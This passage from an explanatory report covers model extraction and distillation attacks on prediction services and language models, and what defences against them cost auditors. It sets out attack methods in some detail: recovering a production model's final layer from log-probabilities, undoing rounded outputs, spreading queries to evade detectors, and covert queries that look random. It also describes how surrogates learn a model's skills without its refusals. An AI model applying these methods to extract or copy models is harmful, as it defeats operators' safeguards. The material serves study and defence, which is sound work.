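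Limits on queries can't prevent this attack, because anyone with a copy of the tree can study it for as long as they like. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend testing a surrogate for such leaks before publishing it, since the owner can't take it back. The hospital could also require every branch to cover at least 50 patients, but the tree would then be less faithful for small groups.

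## Surrogates of large language models

The target models so far have returned labels, probabilities or explanations, and the builder could check a surrogate by comparing its answers with the target's. Large language models write text, and exact agreement is a poor measure of fidelity for them because even two runs of the same model rarely produce the same text. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and services usually choose each token partly at random. Suppose two runs of the same model on the same question pick the same token 95% of the time, as long as they have matched so far. The chance that they still match after 100 tokens is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

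People who copy language models therefore aim to match the target's capability, which is closer to task accuracy than to fidelity. They want a surrogate that solves as many programming problems as the target, even if the two models write different programs.

The training step hardly changes. The builder adjusts the surrogate to make the target's recorded answers more probable. For a prompt x and a recorded answer with tokens y_1 to y_n, the surrogate S minimises

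−Σ_t ln P_S(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)).

Each token is a label, so a 500-token answer gives the builder 500 labels from one query. The builder can also ask the target to grade the surrogate's answers, then train the surrogate to write answers that get high grades. Because a grade is a small output, the fidelity measures for classifiers and scores would also work for a surrogate of the grader.

### What imitators learn

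In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues tested how much ability this training transfers. They trained open language models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. The imitators learned ChatGPT's style better than its factual accuracy. Crowd workers rated the imitators' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but on more targeted tests, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

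That exception matters because a distiller can choose which tasks to cover. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of distillation as very uneven. A developer that lacks its own training pipeline for some capability can improve greatly by distilling data from the leading model in that area.

Many newer models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI hides this reasoning trace and shows users a summary. In November 2026, it published an internal study of how much a surrogate gains from the exact trace. According to *Combatting adversarial distillation*, every surrogate started from the same pretrained model. Some learned only from the target's final answers, summaries and tool use, which users normally see, while others also learned from the exact traces. The difference in performance between the two groups is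 a form of marginal leakage, the extra success an attacker gets from an explanation.

After the first round of training, the surrogates with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. A second round used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. After this round, the surrogate with exact traces was ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and the other surrogate did better with less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI takes the results as a sign that hiding the traces can limit the transfer of dangerous skills, but the results also suggest that a distiller with only the visible output can sometimes do just as well.

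### Recovering a final layer

Training on a model's answers doesn't reveal its parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered some of them from commercial services. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of h numbers, z, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If u_t is the layer's list of weights for token t, the score is

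logit_t = z · u_t = z_1·u_t1 + … + z_h·u_th.

A language model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens but a hidden dimension h of only one or two thousand, so the token scores can't vary independently. For example, an invented model with three tokens and h = 1 might give the scores (2, −1, 3) for one query and (4, −2, 6) for another. If every answer is a multiple of (2, −1, 3), the attacker can conclude that h is 1 and that the three output weights are in the ratio 2 : −1 : 3. A query that gave (1, 0, 2) would show that h is at least 2.

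For a real model, the attacker collects more than h lists of scores and counts how many are linearly independent, which gives h. The same calculation gives the weights up to an unknown linear transformation. This transformation is harmless because the previous layer can undo it without changing any output.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They found that the models had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. The attack relied on the services returning log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) and letting users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

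This attack is similar to solving for the lender's weights, but it recovers only the last layer of the language model. An attacker can't generate text with that layer alone, because the earlier layers compute its input, z.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In the letter, which Computer Weekly quotes in *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of OpenAI and other American laboratories. The same day, Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to replicate its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English.

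Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, followed on 23 February with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company alleged that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Capabilities they allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
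| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

These campaigns could have been much larger than the 2023 experiments. Gudibande and colleagues' largest data set had 150 million tokens, and 16 million exchanges would exceed that at only 10 tokens each. DeepSeek's alleged share would have to average 1,000 tokens per exchange to reach the same size.

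Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, information attached to the requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence concerns who sent the prompts, not how much the answers improved anyone's model. The closest evidence of improvement concerns MiniMax, whose campaign Anthropic says it detected before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

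In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, as well as the three companies in the table. The American agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

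The American companies present this as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. A distiller who collects only useful answers gives the surrogate no examples of refusals, so it can learn to write code without learning which requests to refuse. OpenAI says that harmless coding answers may also teach skills that are useful in a cyberattack. Anthropic's main example is GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic found the model's safeguards easy to get around, and that an American government centre judged it the most capable open model yet for cyber operations. Neither finding shows how much of the model's cyber ability came from Claude or any other American model.

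### Replies and outside evidence

Chinese officials have defended distillation in general and rejected the accusations. American officials raised the subject at meetings in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

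On 27 July, China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾 研究* (unwire.hk, 2026), from a Hong Kong technology site. The ministry pointed to Chinese companies' long investment in basic research and said that American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. By September, China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on Anthropic's October claims.

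Critics also object that the American laboratories trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faced 12 copyright cases in New York. Anthropic has argued that training on copyrighted works is fair use because it transforms them and doesn't prevent the sale of the originals. A distilled model, by contrast, may compete directly with its target, but authors and publishers also complain about competition from language models. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own practices differed from those of the Chinese companies and had no reply by publication.

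The main independent evidence comes from the Reuters investigation, for which journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that the use of American models' answers for training had spread from universities into industry. The Straits Times describes three examples:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. With translations, these became 10,750 training examples for a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.
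- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for dividing programming work among AI agents.

These three papers confirm that Chinese developers train on the output of American models, and they describe the practice openly. All three used OpenAI's models, and they don't confirm the numbers of accounts and exchanges that Anthropic alleges.

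People still disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in the wider Chinese industry. Counting exchanges doesn't measure that role either, because most distillation, according to Interconnects, is routine work in which a language model cleans up or refines existing data. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, as OpenAI did for reasoning traces.

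### Anthropic's October measures

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The measures mainly protect the reasoning traces, which Anthropic considers the most valuable training data. They work in three ways, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*:

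- Anthropic limits the movement of reasoning data between accounts.
- A classifier with two stages blocks attempts to extract the reasoning.
- Repeat offenders face bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Distillers may still collect ordinary answers, which alone gave the better result in some of OpenAI's tests. The estimate can also cover only extraction that Anthropic recognises, so any campaign it misses makes the reduction look larger than it is.

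Anthropic says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It also says it turned away significant revenue. CNN Chile reports that the company expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to defeat the new measures.

OpenAI reported a similar improvement in tests where automated attackers tried to recover hidden reasoning. The attackers' average success rate against reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These are success rates in OpenAI's own tests, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's estimate of how much data real distillers took.

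A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told the news site 36Kr that getting useful data might now take ten attempts, where it once took one. The site unwire.hk, which relays the remark, cautions that the American figures are internal and don't mean that Chinese developers can no longer distil these models.

### An open model as a stand-in

Auditors can ask a closed language model questions, but they can't see how it arrives at an answer. Some researchers instead study an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, and hope that their findings also apply to the closed one. Nobody trains the open model to match the closed one, so it is a surrogate only in the sense of a stand-in.

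In June 2026, Chlenski and colleagues, researchers at Meta, published a test of how well this works. They compared eleven models from four families: Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini. Their main data set was BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. A yes-or-no answer is a small output, so the problem of matching whole texts disappears. For each question, they took the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, which is the log-odds ℓ. In the notation for the final layer,

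ℓ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no) = z · (u_yes − u_no).

They then measured two kinds of fidelity. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between the log-odds of the surrogate S and the target T over all questions:

F_pred = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T).

For attribution fidelity, they removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in log-odds, Δℓ:

F_attr = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T).

Unlike the R² used earlier for scores, r² is not affected by differences of scale, so the surrogate with all the lender's weights doubled would get a perfect 1.

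A surrogate can have high prediction fidelity but low attribution fidelity, as in the example of the lender that used passports and the surrogate that used credit histories.

Across all pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. For an open model paired with a closed one, the case that matters to an auditor, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. When Chlenski and colleagues repeated the measurements, attributions agreed at 0.913 or better, so noise alone does not explain the weaker attribution agreement between models.

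### Agreement on the right answer

Much of the prediction fidelity came from the models getting the same questions right. Suppose two models share no information except the correct answer. Each has log-odds of +2 when the answer is yes and −2 when it is no, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If the two answers are equally common, the variance of each model's log-odds is 4 + 1 = 5 and their covariance is 4. The correlation is therefore 4/5 and r² is 0.64, although both are 0 among questions with the same correct answer.

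Chlenski and colleagues checked for this by calculating fidelity separately for the two correct answers. BoolQ calls them "true" and "false".

| Questions | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

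Within a class, prediction fidelity drops to about the level of attribution fidelity, which hardly changes. When both models are right, prediction fidelity falls below attribution fidelity. Part of this last drop may occur because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation. Even so, an auditor who saw only the 0.718 would overestimate how closely two models' confidence matches from question to question.

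Attribution fidelity also depends on what the auditor removes. When Chlenski and colleagues removed single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168, while prediction fidelity was 0.719. Across all their data sets and settings, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons between two models.

### Why attention patterns mislead

Researchers can also examine an open model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of the text. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.904. This similarity might suggest that the models process the text in the same way, and that an open model's attention shows which sentences affect a closed model's output.

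But attention hardly predicted those effects. The median r² was 0.002 between one model's average attention to a sentence and the change in another model's log-odds when that sentence was removed. A sentence can receive the same attention from two models and still affect their outputs differently.

A breakdown of the attributions helps to explain this. Removing a sentence changes the internal list z by some amount Δz. If v = u_yes − u_no is the direction that separates the two answers, the change in log-odds is

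Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v).

The open models agreed well on the size of the change, ‖Δz‖ (median r² of 0.843), but poorly on its direction relative to v (0.201). So a sentence that strongly affects one model's internal state usually affects another's, but it may push their answers by different amounts or in opposite directions.

An auditor can therefore learn more about a closed model by deleting sentences and watching how the model's answers change than by looking at an open model's attention. Chlenski and colleagues did find cases where the stand-in worked, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by shared words and 29% for choosing at random. On the other prompts, it was right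 only 47% of the time. The Qwen model's confidence in its own answer didn't help to identify the cases where it was a good stand-in.

The study covers only tasks with a few fixed answers, but most people use language models to write longer text. Deleting a sentence can also leave a passage unlike those a model normally receives, so the change in the model's answer may be partly due to the odd input.

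### When the service returns only text

Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because users can't get log-probabilities from them. Restricting a model's outputs can protect it from attacks such as the recovery of its final layer, but it also prevents outsiders from easily checking whether an open model is a fair stand-in for it.

An auditor could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question many times, if the service picks its answers at random according to those probabilities. With n repetitions and a true probability p, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about

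1 / √(n · p · (1 − p)).

To reduce the standard error of the estimated log-odds to 0.5, the auditor must repeat a query 16 times when the answer's probability is 0.5, but about 404 times when it is 0.99. The BoolQ test has 3,270 prompts and 27,516 versions with a part removed, so an auditor with access to log-probabilities needs 30,786 queries per model. If the model gave every answer with 99% probability, an auditor without log-probabilities would need about 12 million queries, close to the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic alleges against MiniMax. The queries would also be highly repetitive and concentrated on one narrow task, which Anthropic lists among the hallmarks of a distillation attack.

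## Technical defences against copying and their cost to auditors

The operator of a prediction service can make its model harder to copy. But the operator doesn't see why people send their queries, so most defences also affect auditors. The size of the effect depends on what the auditor wants to know.

### Coarser answers

The simplest defence is to round the answers. If the invented lender returned probabilities to one decimal, the three queries that revealed its whole model would give these results:

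| Input (x1, x2) | Exact probability | Returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | 0.1 | −2.20 |

The intercept comes out at −0.85 instead of −1, the weight on income at 0.85 instead of 1, and the weight on debt at −1.35 instead of −1. Both the auditor and the attacker therefore get the right signs and roughly the right sizes. The auditor would see that income helps and debt hurts, but would think that debt matters 1.6 times as much as income. If income and debt vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, the attacker's copy would agree with the lender on 92.6% of applicants. It would approve 19.9% of applicants, compared with the lender's 12.5%, so a rival who used it would make many loans that the lender refuses.

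An attacker can undo the rounding with more queries. With debt at 0, the returned value jumps from 0.3 to 0.4 at an income of 0.381, where the exact probability is 0.35, and from 0.4 to 0.5 at an income of 0.799, where it is 0.45. Income and the log-odds both rise by 0.418 between the two jumps, so the weight on income is 1. One jump along the debt axis gives the weight on debt. Finding all three jumps to within 0.001 takes about 30 more queries. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of Amazon's hidden bins in the same way.

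Returning only labels is a stronger defence, because the earlier attacks then needed 20 to 100 times as many queries to copy a model. An auditor can still estimate a group's approval rate just as well, since the 738 random queries in the earlier calculation needed only decisions. But an auditor who wants to know why people are refused can see an input's effect only when it changes the decision.

### Deliberate noise

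An owner can also return slightly wrong answers. Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot (2022) point out that degrading a model's outputs to prevent stealing also makes the service worse for legitimate users.

Prediction poisoning tries to limit this cost by choosing errors that do the most damage to a surrogate's training. *QUEEN* (2024) describes a service that limits how many sensitive queries it answers honestly. For other sensitive queries, it can return

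2 · (surrogate's current answer) − (honest answer).

If the model's actual probability is 0.7 and the attacker's surrogate currently predicts 0.6, the service returns 0.5. Training then pulls the surrogate down towards 0.5, further from 0.7. The service can't see the surrogate, so it has to estimate what the surrogate would predict. An auditor who sent the same query would also get 0.5 and might conclude that the applicant was a borderline case.

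Random errors are easier to remove. Suppose the lender reverses each decision with a probability of 20%, independently each time. An attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. With 35 repetitions, the chance of any mistake in the 26 queries that located the lender's boundary is below 5%. For 260 queries, 48 repetitions are enough. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves more generally that, with a suitable strategy, noisy answers raise the number of queries only by a logarithmic factor, provided the true answer remains the more likely one. A service can defeat simple repetition by always giving the same wrong answer to the same input, although the attacker may then be able to use nearby inputs.

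With the same 20% of decisions reversed, an auditor would measure a 20-point gap in approval rates as 12 points, and would report that the lender was fairer than it is unless they knew the error rate and corrected for it. With the correction, they would need about 2,050 queries instead of 738 for the same precision.

### Watching and pricing queries

Some defences look for suspicious queries without changing the model's answers. PRADA, a well-known detector, measures how far each new query is from the client's earlier ones. In ordinary use these distances should roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when they don't.

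Such a detector could flag some honest audits. An auditer who submits each application twice, changing only the age, produces many pairs that are almost the same distance apart. LIME produces thousands of near-copies of one input. A random sample of real applicants looks much more like ordinary use. The detector is therefore more likely to stop an audit that tests the reasons for the lender's decisions than one that only estimates approval rates.

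Some attackers can avoid detection. Oksuz and colleagues note that attacks using counterfactual explanations need so few queries that they can resemble normal use, and that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. Even a very accurate detector can flag mostly honest customers if attackers are rare. If ten of a service's 100,000 customers are attackers, and the detector catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about 100 of the 110 flagged customers are honest.

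An owner can also slow down suspicious queries instead of blocking them. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a method that makes the user's computer solve a puzzle before it can read an answer, with harder puzzles as the queries reveal more about the model. An auditor who can make only a few queries tries to learn as much as possible from each one, so they would face the same hard puzzles as an attacker.

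### A limit on detection

Better detectors may not prevent copying. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Ari Karchmer studied defences that analyse the distribution of a client's queries to decide whether the client is an attacker. He called such a defence complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can copy the model. He proved that no efficient defence of this kind can meet a basic version of completeness and also be sound for all models that small decision trees can represent.

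The proof depends on an unproven but widely used assumption in cryptography, the hardness of Learning Parity with Noise. The problem is to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits from examples. Each example is a random string plus an extra bit, sometimes wrong, that records whether the secret positions contain an odd number of 1s. Linear algebra would solve the problem efficiently if the extra bit were always right, but nobody knows an efficient method that works despite the errors. Karchmer uses a stronger form of the assumption, which also rules out algorithms that take considerably longer but still less than exponential time.

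Canetti and Karchmer (2021) introduced the attack in *Covert Learning*. They imagined a biologist running experiments in a laboratory where anyone can watch, and showed how to construct queries that look random but contain a structure known only to the person asking. An observer who sees every query and answer learns no more than they would from random examples, while the person asking learns the model. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance, so the detector can't look for queries that depend on earlier answers.

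Detectors may still catch some real attacks, because Karchmer's theorem is limited to small trees and to hidden queries that resemble random inputs, not real applicants. A tree counts as small if its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. Karchmer extended the technique to other distributions in which the features are independent, but only for models that depend on very few of them. A lender that accepts only realistic combinations of age, income and debt may therefore fall outside the proof. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that alter answers or check who is asking.

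An auditor could in principle use the same technique to keep a dishonest lender from recognising an audit and changing its answers. Canetti and Karchmer also devised a version in which the person asking can detect tampering, provided they have some random examples they know to be correct. For an auditor, these might be published records of past decisions.

### Evidence after the fact

Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish defences that prevent an attack from those that only alert the owner to it. Watermarks are the second kind. The owner trains the model to give odd answers to a secret set of inputs, and later checks whether a suspected copy gives the same answers. If there are ten classes and an unrelated model has at most a one in ten chance of matching each secret answer, the chance that it matches at least 12 out of 20 is less than one in ten million.

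A thief may never query the secret inputs, so the copy might not learn the odd answers. The service can instead answer a small share of each customer's queries wrongly and record which ones. With one wrong decision in 200, an auditor's estimate of an approval rate would be off by at most half a percentage point on average. A paired test is more sensitive to these errors. If an auditor submitted 1,000 applications twice, changing only the race, to a lender that ignored race, about ten pairs would get different decisions because of the watermark, and the auditor might mistake these for discrimination.

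Dataset inference is a way to detect copying without changing the model's answers. Models usually treat the records they were trained on slightly differently from similar records outside the training set, for instance by placing them further from the decision boundary. A copy can inherit this difference from its target. To test a suspected copy, the owner compares how it treats the two kinds of record, averaging over many because the difference for any one is small.

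Dataset inference interferes least with an audit of all these defences. But a faithful surrogate built by an auditor may carry the same traces as a stolen copy, particularly if it is a large network. The test can show that someone trained a model on the target's outputs but not whether they had permission.

### Reasoning traces that are bad training data

For language models, some defences change the text so that it is less useful for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, altered how a model picks each token in its reasoning trace. The owner doesn't know which surrogate a distiller will train, so the method uses another model, the proxy, as a stand-in:

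1. Calculate the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters would most increase its error on a chosen task, such as maths problems.
2. Make a second version of the proxy by moving its parameters a small distance ε in that direction.
3. At each step of an answer, calculate the log-probability of every possible next token under both versions. The difference, divided by ε, is the token's score Δ.
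4. Choose the next token with probability proportional to exp(log P_T(token)/τ + λ · Δ), where P_T is the target's usual probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

A token has a high score if the damaged proxy gives it a higher probability than the original proxy does. Training on that token would push the proxy towards the damaged version. For example, suppose the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are −1 and +1. With λ at 0.5 and τ at 1, the second token's probability rises to 0.64. Generating each token requires two extra runs of the proxy but no new training.

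Savani and colleagues used a target with about 7 billion parameters, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the surrogate, so the last two had different designs. The target still solved 70% of the problems when distillation on its traces made the surrogate worse. Making the target's choices random enough to do the same damage reduced its accuracy to 20%.

Later work found that accuracy scores do not measure all the damage these defences do. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling often produced ungrammatical text, nonsense tokens and loops, and that another method, DOGe, produced abrupt changes of subject or repetition. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes reasoning traces that switched languages or became incoherent even though the final answer was right. An auditor who scores only the answers might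 miss this damage, and one who checks the traces for faulty reasoning would be reading text that the defence had altered.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that its method of rewriting traces improved the target's accuracy by as much as 34.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Surrogates trained on the rewritten traces scored about 10%, close to guessing. But a rewritten trace is not the text the model first produced, so an auditor has even less reason to treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

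These defences may also be temporary. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes that claim in its title and tests antidistillation sampling among other defences. OpenAI's experiments with hidden traces also suggested this, because a second round of training by reinforcement learning removed much of the advantage of having the exact traces.

### Noisy explanations

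Owners who explain their models' decisions can also perturb the explanations, but this may do very little to prevent copying. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test on image classifiers in which a simple perturbation changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy by only 0.49 percentage points for house numbers and 0.65 for CIFAR-10. A perturbed explanation can look quite different to a person and still contain most of the information the attack uses.

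Noise had more effect on counterfactual explanations. Ezzeddine and colleagues generated them with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what a system releases. In its basic form, a procedure A satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outputs O,

Pr[A(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) is in O].

With ε at 0.1, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. According to Oksuz and colleagues, copies made with these private counterfactuals were closer in fidelity to copies made without counterfactuals, and the counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness to applicants. However, differential privacy's guarantee covers the people in the data and doesn't limit how well an attacker can copy the model, so any protection against copying is a side effect of the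 noise.

Noise can mislead both attackers and applicants, as the second invented lender shows. It approves applicants when x1 + 2·x2 is at least 9, so an applicant at (2, 1) should be told to aim for (3, 3). If noise moves the advice to (3.4, 2.6), an attacker who relies on it will infer that savings count 1.14 times as much as income, instead of twice as much. But an applicant who follows it will reach a total of only 8.6 and be refused again. The lender could check the advice against its model before sending it, but doing so would reveal something about the model.

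### Faithful explanations that reveal little

In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) tried to keep explanations truthful without making the model easy to copy. Rudin had argued that lenders should use readable models instead of explaining black boxes. But if a lender explains each refusal by showing the rule the readable model applied, an attacker can soon collect all the rules.

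Their method, Faithful Defense, works for models that refuse an application if it meets at least one rule in a list. It explains only refusals, as follows:

1. If an earlier explanation also fits this applicant, give it again.
2. Otherwise, take a rule that the applicant meets.
3. Add up to a set number of other conditions that are true of the applicant. Choose them so that as few people as possible in the owner's data meet the whole combination.

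A lender might refuse everyone with debts above $20,000, which is 200 of the 1,000 people in its records. One of them is a 24-year-old who has been in her job for eight months. The lender could explain her refusal as "debts above $20,000, under 25, and less than a year in current job", a combination that fits only six people. The explanation is true, because the lender refuses everyone who fits it, but an attacker learns the decision for six people instead of 200.

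Finding the best conditions is NP-hard, but a simple method that adds one condition at a time rules out at least 63% as many people as the best choice would, and it usually ran in less than 0.1 seconds. Zhong and colleagues tested Faithful Defense on three credit data sets with up to 2,000 queries, against attackers who knew the distribution of each feature separately. On the two larger data sets, the attackers' copies usually matched the target less well than when the lender revealed its actual rules or added random conditions. Sometimes the copies were no better than those made without explanations. The benefit was less clear on the smallest data set, which had 480 records.

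No one the models approved met the conditions in any of these explanations. When the researchers used LIME's explanations in the same way, they wrongly predicted a refusal for 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% of the people the three models approved. LIME's inaccuracy sometimes protected the models better. After about 1,000 queries, attackers who changed one important feature at a time could do slightly better against Faithful Defense than against LIME, because they could build Faithful Defense's truthful explanations into their copies.

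Whether these explanations are faithful enough depends on what the reader needs. Zhong and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant meets, even if it also contains others. They defend this by noting that the lender could split its rule into several narrower ones without changing any decision. But the 24-year-old would reasonably think her age counted against her, when the lender ignores it. If she waited until her next birthday, she would still be refused. An auditor could make the same mistake and accuse the lender of age discrimination. A lender that did use age could also hide it among irrelevant conditions.

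Faithful Defense is designed not to tell people how to get a different decision, because such advice would reveal which features the model uses. An auditor with query access could still identify those features by changing one at a time, but a detector is likely to flag such queries.

### Separate access for auditors

Most of these conflicts arise because the service treats all users alike. An owner could instead verify auditors' identities and give them exact probabilities, complete explanations and an exemption from query limits. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviewed 57 studies of privacy and explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that its recommendations included tailoring explanations to the recipient's role.

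An owner who gives an auditor the model's exact answers has to trust the auditor not to leak them or lose them to a thief. Supervised access can reduce this risk. The auditor runs tests on the owner's computers and takes away only summary results, such as approval rates for each group. The auditor can still test with exact answers but keeps no records that could train a copy. However, the owner can see what the auditor is testing.

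Another option is to restrict the kind of query allowed. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* proposes a fixed number of "cross-group queries". It proves that finding a small set of these queries that would identify the model is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. This doesn't prove that the model can't be copied, since an attacker may accept an approximate copy or may not need the smallest set of queries. In one of the paper's examples, an audit narrows 1,000 possible models to only 20, which removes 5.64 of about 10 bits of uncertainty.

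The public has to trust that the lender hasn't connected the auditor's account to a fairer model than the one customers get. A cryptographic commitment like the one in ExpProof can help only if customers can also check that their own decisions come from the committed model. Auditors can also ask real customers for their decisions and compare them with the special account's answers. If the two models gave different decisions for 5% of applicants, a random sample of 59 customers would reveal at least one difference with 95% probability. Detecting a difference confined to a small group would require a separate sample from that group. The lender must not know in advance which customers are taking part.

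## What law and contracts allow

A model's owner can offer auditors separate access but usually doesn't have to. Without it, an auditor and an attacker may send the model the same queries. Whether those queries are lawful depends on how each got access, which terms they accepted and what they do with the answers.

### Trade secrets

Owners of closed models rely heavily on trade secret law, and an owner whose model leaks can lose that protection, as Oliynyk and colleagues point out. In the EU, information is a trade secret if it is secret and commercially valuable for that reason, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. American law uses a similar test. Neither law gives the owner a monopoly on the information, so a rival who works it out by fair means may use it.

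The US Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", which include theft, bribery and misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive lets people learn a secret by observing, studying or testing a publicly available product. It doesn't specify whether an online prediction service counts as a product, and its preamble allows contracts to forbid reverse engineering. The Directive also protects people who acquire a secret to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, which could help an auditor who exposes illegal discrimination.

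The three queries that revealed the invented lender's weights look like reverse engineering, because the outsider sent ordinary inputs and did some algebra. But an owner can argue that large-scale automated querying is different, and an American court accepted a version of that argument in a case about insurance quotes.

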